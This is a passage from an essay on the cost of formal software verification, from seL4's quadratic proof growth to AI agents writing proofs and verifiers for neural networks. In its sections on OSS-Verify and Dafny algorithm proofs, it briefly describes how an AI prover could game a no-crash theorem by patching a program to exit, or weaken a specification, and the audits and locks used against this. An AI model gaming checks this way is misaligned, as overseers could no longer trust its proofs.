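Dividing by the length of the specification instead would be fair only if proofs grew in proportion to specifications. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that proofs grow faster than specifications. The study covered 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of Isabelle proof. They came from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other projects, one on a dialect of Java and one on a SAT solver, which searches for values that make a true-or-false formula true.

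For each lemma, they measured the size of the statement by counting the distinct definitions needed to state it, including the definitions that other definitions use. For example, the count for "refunds stay within the budget" would include "refund", "budget" and everything used to define them. They measured the size of the proof by counting the lines in the lemma and in all the lemmas from the same project that it relies on.

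They then fitted a curve, ax² + bx + c, to the proof sizes in each project, where x is the size of the statement. In *Automation for Proof Engineering*, the thesis version of the study, Matichuk (2018) reports R² values from 0.15 to 0.85. R² is the share of the variation in proof size that the curve accounts for. It was lowest for seL4's confidentiality proofs, where a was slightly negative, so the curve bent slightly downward.

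Matichuk and colleagues attributed the poor fit to statements that mention large definitions their proofs never use. For example, "C or not C" is true whatever C means, so its proof takes one step, but its measured size is large if C rests on 300 other definitions. When they recounted without the unused definitions, R² rose to between 0.69 and 0.94, and all six curves bent upward. This "idealized" size is a reasonable correction, but calculating it requires a finished proof, so it can't directly forecast the effort a new proof will take. Klein and colleagues suggest that an engineer could approximate it in advance by removing obviously irrelevant definitions.

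For seL4's invariants, the fitted curve for lines of proof is 0.04325x² − 4.399x + 100.4, where x is the idealized size of the statement. The main theorem has an idealized size of 949, for which the curve gives about 34,900 lines, and the actual proof has 32,214. For a statement half that size, the curve gives about 7,750 lines, so doubling the size multiplies the proof length by about 4.5, close to the factor of 4 for a pure square.

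Matichuk attributes the quadratic growth to the structure of such proofs, which typically have to establish each of n properties for each of k lines of code. If the refund harness has five tools and five rules, showing that every tool preserves every rule takes 25 small proofs. With ten tools and ten rules, it takes 100.

Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) compared nine projects connected with seL4 and found a strong linear relationship between person-weeks of work and lines of proof. Together with the quadratic result, this implies that doubling a specification quadruples the effort, so a kernel with a specification twice as long as seL4's would take about 44 person-years instead of 11. Doubling the code probably has a similar effect, because Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) found that longer code in seL4 came with longer specifications. This reasoning has a weakness, which Klein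 and colleagues acknowledge. The quadratic result counts the definitions in a statement, whereas the length of a specification is measured in lines, and nobody has shown that the two grow together.

Even where the quadratic relationship holds, it doesn't by itself predict how long a proof will be, because the coefficients vary between sets of proofs. For a statement with an idealized size of 1,000, the curve for seL4's invariants predicts about 39,000 lines of proof and the curve for its access-control proofs about 5,200, partly because the access-control proofs could reuse the invariants already proved. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on an online library of 215 Isabelle projects. Only about 50 of them had an R² above 0.7. These were mainly about software verification, and even among them the coefficient *a* ranged from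 0.07 to 21.29. In one project with a poor fit, almost every lemma mentioned the same large definition, so nearly all the statements had the same size however long their proofs were.

Some exceptions are unavoidable. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but a short program that searches for a counterexample would be at least as hard to verify as the theorem is to prove, while a 100,000-line program that returns immediately is trivial to verify. Matichuk expects few real programs to resemble either, since most verification involves routinely checking each property against each part of the code.

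All of this evidence comes from interactive proofs. Heiser finds quadratic growth plausible for automated provers too, but says it isn't guaranteed. If it does hold for them, a fair comparison of the systems in the table divides the size of the proof by the square of the size of the specification, both in thousands of lines. This gives 6.9 for seL4 and 8.3 for SeKVM, so SeKVM's apparent advantage disappears. The ratio is 48 for CertiKOS and 2.7 for Ironclad, whose low ratio is consistent with its leaving most of the proof search to a solver. Four systems are too few to support much stronger conclusions.

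### Splitting the specification into modules

If proof effort really grows with the square, engineers can save a lot by dividing a system into parts. Let the effort be V = cS² for a specification of size S. With k independent modules, each with a specification of size S/k, the total is

k · c(S/k)² = cS²/k = V/k

If proof effort grows with the square of specification length, splitting a specification evenly into ten modules would cut the effort from 11 person-years to 1.1. Heiser calls this calculation "vastly over-simplified". The saving is smaller if the split is uneven. If one of two modules contains 90% of the specification, the effort only falls to 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the original. The modules' specifications also have to describe how the modules interact, so their combined length exceeds that of the original. With two modules, the saving disappears once each needs a specification 71%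 as long as the original, since 2 × 0.71² ≈ 1. Someone also has to prove that the modules together satisfy the overall specification.

The C compiler CompCert suggests that dividing a proof into parts saves some effort in practice. A compiler works in passes, each translating one intermediate language into the next, and its proof can be divided the same way. Donaldson (2026) counts about 6,000 lines of compiler, 4,000 lines defining the languages it translates between and 32,000 lines of proof. Relative to the square of the specification's length, CompCert's proof is less than a third as long as seL4's, though lines of Rocq and lines of Isabelle aren't strictly comparable.

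seL4 itself is hard to split. The purpose of a microkernel is to move everything that can run outside the kernel out of it, and Heiser says that in what remains, almost everything is connected to everything else. For example, before seL4 reuses a region of memory, it makes a single pointer comparison to find out whether anything there is still in use. Klein explains that this quick test is sufficient only because of several invariants about the whole of memory, including that every object in use has an access token somewhere. The proof that deletion is safe therefore depends on all the code that creates, moves or removes tokens. Heiser adds that every supposedly simpler or more modular counterpart he has seen gave up generality, performance or both.

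Software that runs on top of the kernel can be more modular than the kernel itself. Heiser and colleagues cite the quadratic result as one reason they built LionsOS, an operating system, from small components with narrow interfaces. seL4 isolates the components, so engineers should be able to verify each one separately, although the team has left those proofs for later. An agent's harness can also be split into small components. If one of them holds the only access token for the payment tool, the budget proof doesn't need to cover the code that searches orders or formats messages.

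### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof applies only to the version of the code it describes, so changing the code usually means changing the proof. Klein reports that for local optimizations of seL4, the extra proof work was small and roughly proportional to the change. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify.

Changes that affected the whole kernel took far more proof effort. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months of programming and 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof, about 32% of all the verification effort up to then. Adding *reply capabilities*, the tokens for answering messages, took the most proof effort relative to the size of the change. It changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel creates such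 a token when a program receives a message and deletes it after a single use. Before this change, the kernel had created and deleted tokens only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on those conditions. Some of the conditions did not hold in the new code, so the team had to add special cases or change invariants and prove them again for the entire kernel.

Donaldson recalls a 1979 critique in which DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis saw no reason to think that verifying a modified program would be any easier than verifying the original. For seL4 it has been easier, with even the bad cases taking well under half of the original effort. But a small change can still take a year, and it is hard to predict which ones will. A developer on the seL4 mailing list called predicting the effort of re-proof "a bit of a black art". However, the seL4 website reports no functional correctness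 defects in the verified code since 2009, so the team has not needed the bug fixes that account for many changes to ordinary software.

Proofs that rely on SMT solvers can fail even when the program's meaning hasn't changed. The solver's rules of thumb for handling "for every" statements depend on the exact form of the formula, so renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can make a working proof time out. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon Web Services, a heavy user of Dafny, that small, seemingly unrelated edits broke proofs in production projects. In Amazon's verified authorization engine, which decides who may access what, the problem grew with the code until it delayed deployments.

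## What machine-written proofs have done to the cost

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to take over writing proofs soon and make formal verification mainstream. Kleppmann considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because if a model produces nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

### The generate-and-check loop

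Suppose an AI agent has to prove that the refund harness stays within its budget. A function pay(t, R) takes the total t already spent and a list R of requested amounts. It adds each amount to the total unless that would bring the total above 1,000, and returns the final total. The theorem is that pay(0, R) ≤ 1000 for every list R.

The agent tries induction on the length of the list and gets stuck on the case where the harness approves the first request, a. The proof assistant then displays the unfinished proof:

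- known: a ≤ 1000
- known: pay(0, rest) ≤ 1000
- to prove: pay(a, rest) ≤ 1000

The second known fact applies only when nothing has been spent yet, but the harness has just spent *a* dollars. So the agent changes the theorem to "pay(t, R) ≤ 1000 for every t ≤ 1000", which includes the original theorem as the case t = 0, and starts the proof again. The assumption now covers every starting total up to 1,000, including the one after the first request, and the checker accepts the proof.

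*Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) describes a system that runs this loop without human help. One agent writes functions in Rocq, and another writes specifications and proofs. When Rocq rejects something, the responsible agent receives the error, the unfinished proof and the source code that caused it. In 30 minutes the system produced a verified interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. With Dafny instead of Rocq, the same system did not finish in 30 minutes, apparently because a solver timeout gives the agent much less information than an unfinished proof does. This was only one run with each tool, but it is consistent with the trouble Amazon's engineers had with Dafny.

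Each round of the loop takes computer time. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) presents Accord, a system whose agents prove that C libraries meet their requirements. In its four benchmarks, calls to Rocq took 79% to 95% of the time the agents' tools were running, because Rocq had to recompile each changed file and the files that depend on it. In each benchmark, the three functions that used the most *tokens* (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) accounted for at least 67% of the total, so the cost of a proof can depend heavily on a few hard functions.

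*RAIN* (2026) introduces an agent specialized in Rocq proofs. The agent cost 49% less to run than the general coding agent Claude Code with one model and 17% less than OpenAI's Codex with another, at similar success rates.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, skipped the loop and trained a small model to write a whole Isabelle proof in one attempt. It proved 52% of 660 existing seL4 theorems. The model received the relevant definitions and lemmas with each theorem, and the seL4 team had already done the work of finding them, so this result doesn't mean that the model could have saved half of seL4's cost.

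### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest project so far is Anthropic and Theorem's OSS-Verify, in which the AI model Claude proves that fuzz harnesses never crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually runs fuzz harnesses to look for bugs.

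The pipeline that Lim and colleagues describe compiles a library and one of its fuzz harnesses into a single program for RISC-V processors. The compiler adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes, so proving that the program never crashes also rules out errors that would otherwise corrupt data silently. The pipeline then combines the program with formal models of the processor and of Linux to generate the theorem that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally whatever the modeled operating system does. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

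The proofs cover 239 of these test programs and typically have about 600,000 lines each. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines, more than a thousand times the length of the original seL4 proof. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The theorems cover only programs that run in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. The agent could not complete proofs for some other programs, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications too.

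When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the new version. Patching also lets Claude cheat, since a program that exits immediately never crashes. The pipeline penalizes patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs all patches for an audit. Claude found hundreds of bugs this way. Some of them only appear with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to generate.

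For most purposes, "never crashes" is a weak specification. A library that never crashes can still read a price of $40 as $400. The theorem is stronger if the fuzz harness includes a correctness check. For example, some harnesses compress data, decompress it and crash if the result differs from the original, so a no-crash proof also shows that no data is lost.

The fuzz harnesses also call only 22.1% of a library's functions on average, according to Lim and colleagues, who examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. For cJSON, a library that reads and writes JSON data, the figure is 6.5%. The proof can miss a bug even in a function that the harness does call. In their example, a function that reads data piece by piece limits each request to the total length of the data instead of the length still unread. With 64 bytes of data, a second 40-byte read runs 16 bytes past the end.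 The fuzz harness reads only once, so the no-crash theorem is true despite the bug.

Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write broader harnesses, which turn the input into any legal sequence of calls and reach 89.3% of the functions. Running tests with these harnesses was enough to expose new bugs. They left the proofs as a challenge for others, because a prover must now find an invariant that holds after any number of calls, such as "the reading position never exceeds the length of the data", instead of following one fixed sequence. Nobody yet knows how much this would add to the price of OSS-Verify's proofs.

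### Proofs that the result is right

In November 2026 Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, whose agents prove properties of compiled programs in Lean, and applied it to the encrypted messenger Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports over three million lines of proof about Signal's core cryptographic protections. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million, perhaps because it counts more of the files. As with OSS-Verify, the proof is about a test program, which here sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages but doesn't use all of Signal's library.

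The proofs took four weeks, according to *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026). Human experts decided what to prove, and people had to review only about 1% of the code base. DeepMind also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the system proved that the altered version was insecure. Two known bugs are a small sample, but this is a useful test of the specification because no such proof could exist if the specification were too weak to exclude them.

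Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, used Claude to prove full functional correctness for 37 published algorithms, mainly about graphs. Many of the proofs took between a few hours and a few days. Before Claude starts on a proof, a person approves the algorithm's formal specification. A tool then locks the specification and every definition it uses, so that Claude can't make the proof easier by weakening them.

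Claude also tests each loop invariant before trying to prove it, because a test takes far less time than a failed proof attempt. One test takes a state from a real run, changes it in a way the invariant allows, executes the loop body once, and checks the invariant again. If the invariant no longer holds, it is too weak for a proof by induction, even if it is true in every real run.

Rich specifications took fairly little effort to write in this project because textbooks already contain them. For example, the specification for one intricate algorithm is one sentence long. The algorithm determines whether a graph is triconnected, which roughly means that the graph stays connected when any two of its points are removed.

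A specification can also look richer than it is. Fang and Xiong's interpreter comes with theorems about what each instruction does. According to one, a jump instruction goes to the address given by a certain formula. But the code computes the address with the same formula and helper function, so the proof only has to unfold the definition, and the theorem would hold even if the helper were wrong. Another theorem, that the address is always even, does constrain the helper. This kind of overlap between specification and code probably helped the agents finish in 30 minutes, with 1,859 lines of Rocq.

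In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents rewrite functions from CPython in Lean and prove theorems about the Lean versions. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. The agents have finished 16% of it, in 613,318 lines. Their work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt memory. The theorems hold for the Lean versions, and only tests check that these match the original C code.

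In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a similar case at Anthropic, where a few short prompts to formalize some code led to 16 bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but don't think it shows that the remaining code is correct.

### An operating system in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) give the most detailed record of costs in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, slightly fewer than seL4's, but it also includes a file system and runs on several processor cores at once.

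The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This requires the kernel to start programs, share the processor cores among them and read files correctly, even after a power failure. But the theorem is a safety property, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to check that it does print. They have not proved noninterference either, so one program might still be able to learn another's data.

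| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Time from first idea to finished proof | 102 days |
| Prompts typed by the two authors | 6,058, half of them 13 words or shorter |
| Tool calls by the agents | 501,905 |
| Tokens written by the agents | 235.3 million |
| Tokens read by the agents | 174.3 billion |
| Rocq written by the agents | 1.27 million lines |
| Claude subscriptions | under $3,000 |

The counts of prompts, tool calls and tokens are slightly too low, because about 9% of the sessions are missing from the record.

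Even if both authors worked on xv6 every day, they spent less than 0.6 person-years on it, compared with 11 for seL4's two refinement proofs. At the seL4 team's rate of about 15,000 lines of proof per person-year, 1.27 million lines would have taken 84 person-years. That comparison exaggerates the saving, since people would probably have written a shorter proof. When an agent later translated everything from Rocq to Lean, the Lean version was about half as long.

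The $3,000 is also low because it reflects flat-rate subscriptions rather than per-token prices. The agents read about 356,000 tokens for every message they wrote, mostly text they had read before, which providers store and sell at a discount. At, say, 50 cents per million stored tokens, the reading alone would have cost about $86,000, which is still little compared with the salaries for 11 person-years.

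The proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, a kernel that many students and teachers had already studied. In one, the kernel failed to switch on a processor setting at start-up. Its developers had tested it only on an emulator that switches the setting on by default, so their tests could not have revealed the mistake. Another bug emerged during work on the specification of the command that ends a process. If someone gave the command the number 0, the kernel marked an unused slot, and some later process died as soon as it started. This didn't crash the kernel or break any of its internal rules, so a proof that the kernel never crashes would have missed it.

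Maintaining the proof also took little effort. The theorem is about the compiled kernel, so almost any change to the source code moves addresses and breaks proofs. The proof was updated 26 times to match new versions of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. But most of these changes were mechanical, so we can't infer from them how much work it would take today to re-verify a change like seL4's reply capabilities, which took a person-year.

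### Rich specifications and thin ones

The table lists the main projects roughly in order of how much their specifications say.

| Project | What the theorems state | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Verify | 239 test programs never crash | a few weeks | built the pipeline and audited patches |
| RISC-V interpreter | each instruction has the listed effects | 30 minutes | wrote the requirements |
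| Signal | selected security guarantees hold for messages between two people | four weeks | chose the guarantees and reviewed about 1% of the code |
| 37 algorithms | every result meets a standard definition | hours to a few days for many of them | approved each specification and guided the proofs |
| xv6 | only permitted output appears, even after power failures | 102 days | planned the proof and designed its main abstractions |

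Richer specifications still seem to need more proof. OSS-Verify and xv6 make a fairly good comparison, because both proofs are in Rocq and about RISC-V machine code. OSS-Verify has about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction. The kernel part of the xv6 proof has about 83, though some of the difference must come from the extra hardware and multiple cores.

Agents now do proof work that people used to do. If Matichuk is right that proofs grow quadratically because every property has to be checked against every part of the code, then agents have taken over the part of the effort that grows fastest. They made about 83 tool calls for each prompt that Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed, and many of those prompts were as simple as "finish the consoleintr proof".

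The people in these projects still had to decide what to prove and how to organize the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the xv6 proof in detail, and in their longest prompts they told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. An early account, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, described Claude Code as able to complete many complex proof steps but in need of a human "project manager". That description still fits the xv6 work, although agents now need much less help with individual proofs.

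AI has made rich specifications much easier to prove, but so far mainly for experts who already know what they want to prove. Only thin specifications have become easy enough to prove for a hundred libraries at once, because a program can generate them from existing tests. A company could probably prove with little human work that its refund harness won't crash. To prove that every refund is correct, it would first need a formal version of its policy, which no existing test contains.

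Kleppmann was therefore right about the cost of proofs, and his prediction came true sooner than most people would have guessed. AI companies and researchers ran nearly all of these projects, so verification is not yet mainstream. Kleppmann also hoped that AI would prove its own code correct, but the three largest projects verified code that people had already written.

Kleppmann expected the main difficulty to shift to the specification, but thought that writing one would still be far easier than writing a proof by hand. The xv6 project supports both points. The definitions of what may appear on the screen and what counts as a consistent file system take up 1,591 lines, about 0.1% of what the agents wrote. But to know exactly what the theorem guarantees, a reader also has to understand about 3,000 lines that model the memory, devices and disk, as well as a standard model of the processor.

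## Proofs about the learned model itself

The proofs in the previous section are about ordinary code, in which each line has a purpose that a proof can build on. A learned model consists of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs were good enough, and usually nobody can say what any one of them is for. Most neural network verifiers therefore don't look for a reason why the model works. They take a set of inputs, calculate from the weights which outputs are possible, and compare those with the specification. They try to prove

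∀x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ Y

where f is the function that the network computes, X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of permitted outputs. This covers a single call to the network, whereas an agent's run contains many.

### Calculating the possible outputs

Many networks are built from units that add up their inputs with certain weights and then apply the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two models each estimate what share of a kettle's price the shop should refund. A small network measures how far the estimates x₁ and x₂ are apart:

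y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both estimates lie between 0 and 1, and the shop wants a proof that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method calculates an interval for each quantity in turn:

- x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], and so does x₂ − x₁
- each ReLU therefore lies in [0, 1]
- y therefore lies in [0, 2]

This is correct but too imprecise to prove the property. y could only be 2 if x₁ were both larger and smaller than x₂, and the intervals don't rule this out. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

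Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first unit outputs x₁ − x₂ and the second outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which lies in [0, 1]. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs x₂ − x₁, so y = x₂ − x₁, which also lies in [0, 1]. Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1.

Verifiers can often avoid a split by bounding each unit with a straight line instead of a constant. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of its graph. With z = x₁ − x₂, this gives

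y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The two occurrences of z cancel because the lines represent how both units depend on it. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up across layers, so the verifier usually still has to split.

### Why verification can take exponential time

A unit is *stable* if the bounds show that its input never changes sign. It then always passes its input on or always outputs zero, so it needs no split. Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

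Verifiers rarely have to check all of these combinations. Some are impossible, such as both units in the example being positive. A method called *branch and bound* splits one unit, recalculates the bounds for each half, and splits a half again only if its bounds don't settle the question.

However, no method is likely to be fast on every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. We can see why it is hard by turning 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The sum of such units over all clauses is therefore 0 exactly when every clause is true.

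The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in 3-SAT. To exclude them, the network calculates ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x. This is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. A verifier that proves the two sums are never both 0 has therefore proved that no choice satisfies the clauses. A verifier that could always do this quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

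This concerns the worst case. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### From aircraft networks to VNN-COMP

Katz and colleagues tested their solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each piece of advice. Each property they tested gives ranges for the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Earlier tools could handle only networks about a tenth as large. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the progress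 mainly to treating ReLU as a basic operation of the solver's logic, which let the solver postpone splits until it needed them.

Some of the original proofs took days, and some never finished. VNN-COMP now allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property, and in 2026 three tools solved them all. The property holds in 139 of the combinations and has a counterexample in the other 47. The properties cover only the advice the networks give, and whether the aircraft then stay apart also depends on how they move.

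Eleven teams entered the competition in 2026. Eight had entered the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Almost a third of the problems concern one kind of tiny network that classifies sentences. Without those problems, the tool's rate is 91%.

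| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| drone controller | 275 | the controller keeps a simulated drone stable | 80 of 80 |
| sentence classifier | about 4,000 | similar sentences get the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the advice meets a condition in certain situations | 186 of 186 |
| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | tiny changes to an image don't change its class | 123 of 200 |
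| image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | the same | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | the same, for changes to between one pixel value and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters doesn't determine how hard a problem is. The transformers, which use the architecture behind language models, have the lowest rate in the table with less than a thousandth of VGGNet's parameters. This is partly because the benchmark's organizers removed all the easy cases. But transformers also multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input, and these operations are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is.

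The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. That result deserves suspicion because ACT came tenth overall and received penalties for ten answers elsewhere. This benchmark can hardly expose a false proof, since its designers also removed the cases in which they could find a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to supply a proof when they report that a property holds. So these results are not machine-checked proofs in the sense used here. The trusted base includes the whole verifier, and most verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs on rounded ones.

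AI has changed this field too. Two researchers used Claude Code to create Vibecheck, the tool in second place, in two months. It solved 3,108 problems.

The competition's specification language has also become more expressive. Its new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, can state properties that involve several networks or several calls to the same one. One example is *monotonicity*, which requires that raising an input never lowers the output. Like the hyperproperties described earlier, it compares two runs. The organizers added 50 monotonicity problems about the ACAS Xu networks this year, and the property turned out to be false in all 50.

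### Why the regions are small

Most of these properties concern inputs close to one known example, mainly because nobody can write a formula for "photograph of a broken kettle". An engineer can instead take one such photograph and require the network to give the same answer for all images that differ from it by at most ε in each color value. This property is called *local robustness*. For the vision transformers in the table, ε is 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. In another benchmark, a camera moves by up to a hundredth of a millimeter.

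For color images of 32 by 32 pixels, the region for ε = 1/255 makes up about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of all possible images. Nearly all the images outside it are meaningless noise, but all other photographs of kettles are outside it too.

Larger regions make more units unstable, which widens the bounds and adds cases. They can also make the network less accurate, since it must be trained to ignore larger changes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One trained for ε = 2/255 classifies 84% of test images correctly, and the verifier can prove local robustness for 66%. A similar network trained for ε = 8/255 classifies only 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

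The exceptions have few inputs. In one benchmark, the task is to determine whether a controller is safe in every state of its system, but each state consists of only two to six numbers, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

Some researchers aim for *global robustness*, which requires a model to give the same answer for every pair of similar inputs, not just for inputs near one example. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) develops bounds for this purpose. A useful classifier can't satisfy the property literally, because two very similar inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between "broken" and "intact" get different answers. A realistic definition has to make an exception for inputs near the boundary.

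For text, it is even less clear what a region should be. The sentence classifiers in the table decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, converted them the same way, and took the smallest box containing the results. The property requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the box. The property failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Even where it holds, a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

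### Connecting the network to the problem

*Vehicle* (2024) calls this distance between the problem and the network's inputs the *embedding gap*, and presents a tool to bridge it. The gap exists even for simple numbers. Suppose a network recommends a refund for orders from $50 to $200, and the shop wants proof that the refund never exceeds the price. Networks learn better from small numbers, so the harness converts a price p to x = (p − 100)/50 and converts the output y back to a refund of 100 + 50y dollars. For the network, the shop's rule then becomes

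−1 ≤ x ≤ 2 → y ≤ x

If an engineer does this conversion by hand and makes a mistake, the verifier may prove something unrelated to refunds. With Vehicle, the engineer writes the rule in dollars together with the conversion, and the tool produces the query for the verifier. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, 2025) describes two further uses of the same specification. It can guide training, so that the network is more likely to satisfy the rule. Once the verifier has confirmed that the network satisfies the specification, Vehicle can also export it to a proof assistant as a lemma for a larger proof about the network and the software and environment around it. Unless the verifier also produces a proof, the proof assistant has to accept this lemma without checking it.

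Vehicle's developers used it to verify a car controller in what they call a toy scenario. They believe this was the first complete proof of such a system to combine an automated verifier with a proof assistant. Daggitt notes that verifiers can so far handle only linear specifications of small to medium-sized networks. Vehicle also can't supply the missing formula for "broken" when the input is a photograph or a customer's message.

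### Compact proofs

None of the methods described so far uses any understanding of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove more about a network by first finding out what its weights do, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Their theorems also have a wider scope, giving a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs.

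The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers range from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, each with a single *attention head*, the part that sets how much each position in the input influences the answer. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

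Inspection of the weights showed that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 30 and 20, the 30 gets about 230,000 times as much attention, so the model outputs 30.

Each proof combines a program C, which reads a model's weights and calculates a number, with a theorem that for every model of this architecture, the number is at most the model's true accuracy. Running C on a particular model gives a proven lower bound on that model's accuracy, and a record of the run completes the proof. Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

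The longest proof tries all the inputs. A much shorter one uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies. Suppose the largest number is 30, the last is 20 and the other two are 7 and 12. Roughly speaking, if the model is right when the other two are both 7, and also when they are both 12, then it is right when they are 7 and 12. So C only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

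To get below this, C can't look at all combinations of three numbers any more. It considers parts of the model separately and assumes the worst case for each, which can throw away a lot. For example, suppose the model's margin for the right answer is the sum of two parts:

| | Part A | Part B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest number is small | 0 | between 9 and 11 | at least 9 |
| largest number is large | 10 | between −1 and 1 | at least 9 |

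The separate worst cases are 0 and −1, which give a margin of −1 and prove nothing. But C can first move the average of part B, which is 10 in the first row and 0 in the second, to part A. Part A is then 10 in both rows, and what remains of part B is at least −1, so C gets the true minimum of 9. This trick works well if someone already knows which parts of the model vary with which numbers.

| What C checks | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
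|---|---|---|
| all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| pairs of numbers, with the worst case for the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| the same without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof seems to be the best trade-off, since it gives up less than five percentage points and is about four million times shorter. Its advantage also grows with K. For ten numbers, trying all inputs would mean running the model 10¹⁸ times, while the second proof would need only about six times as much computation as before.

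Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose weights fitted the simplified description better. The bound can therefore be used to test an explanation of a network. An explanation that leads only to a bound near zero is missing something.

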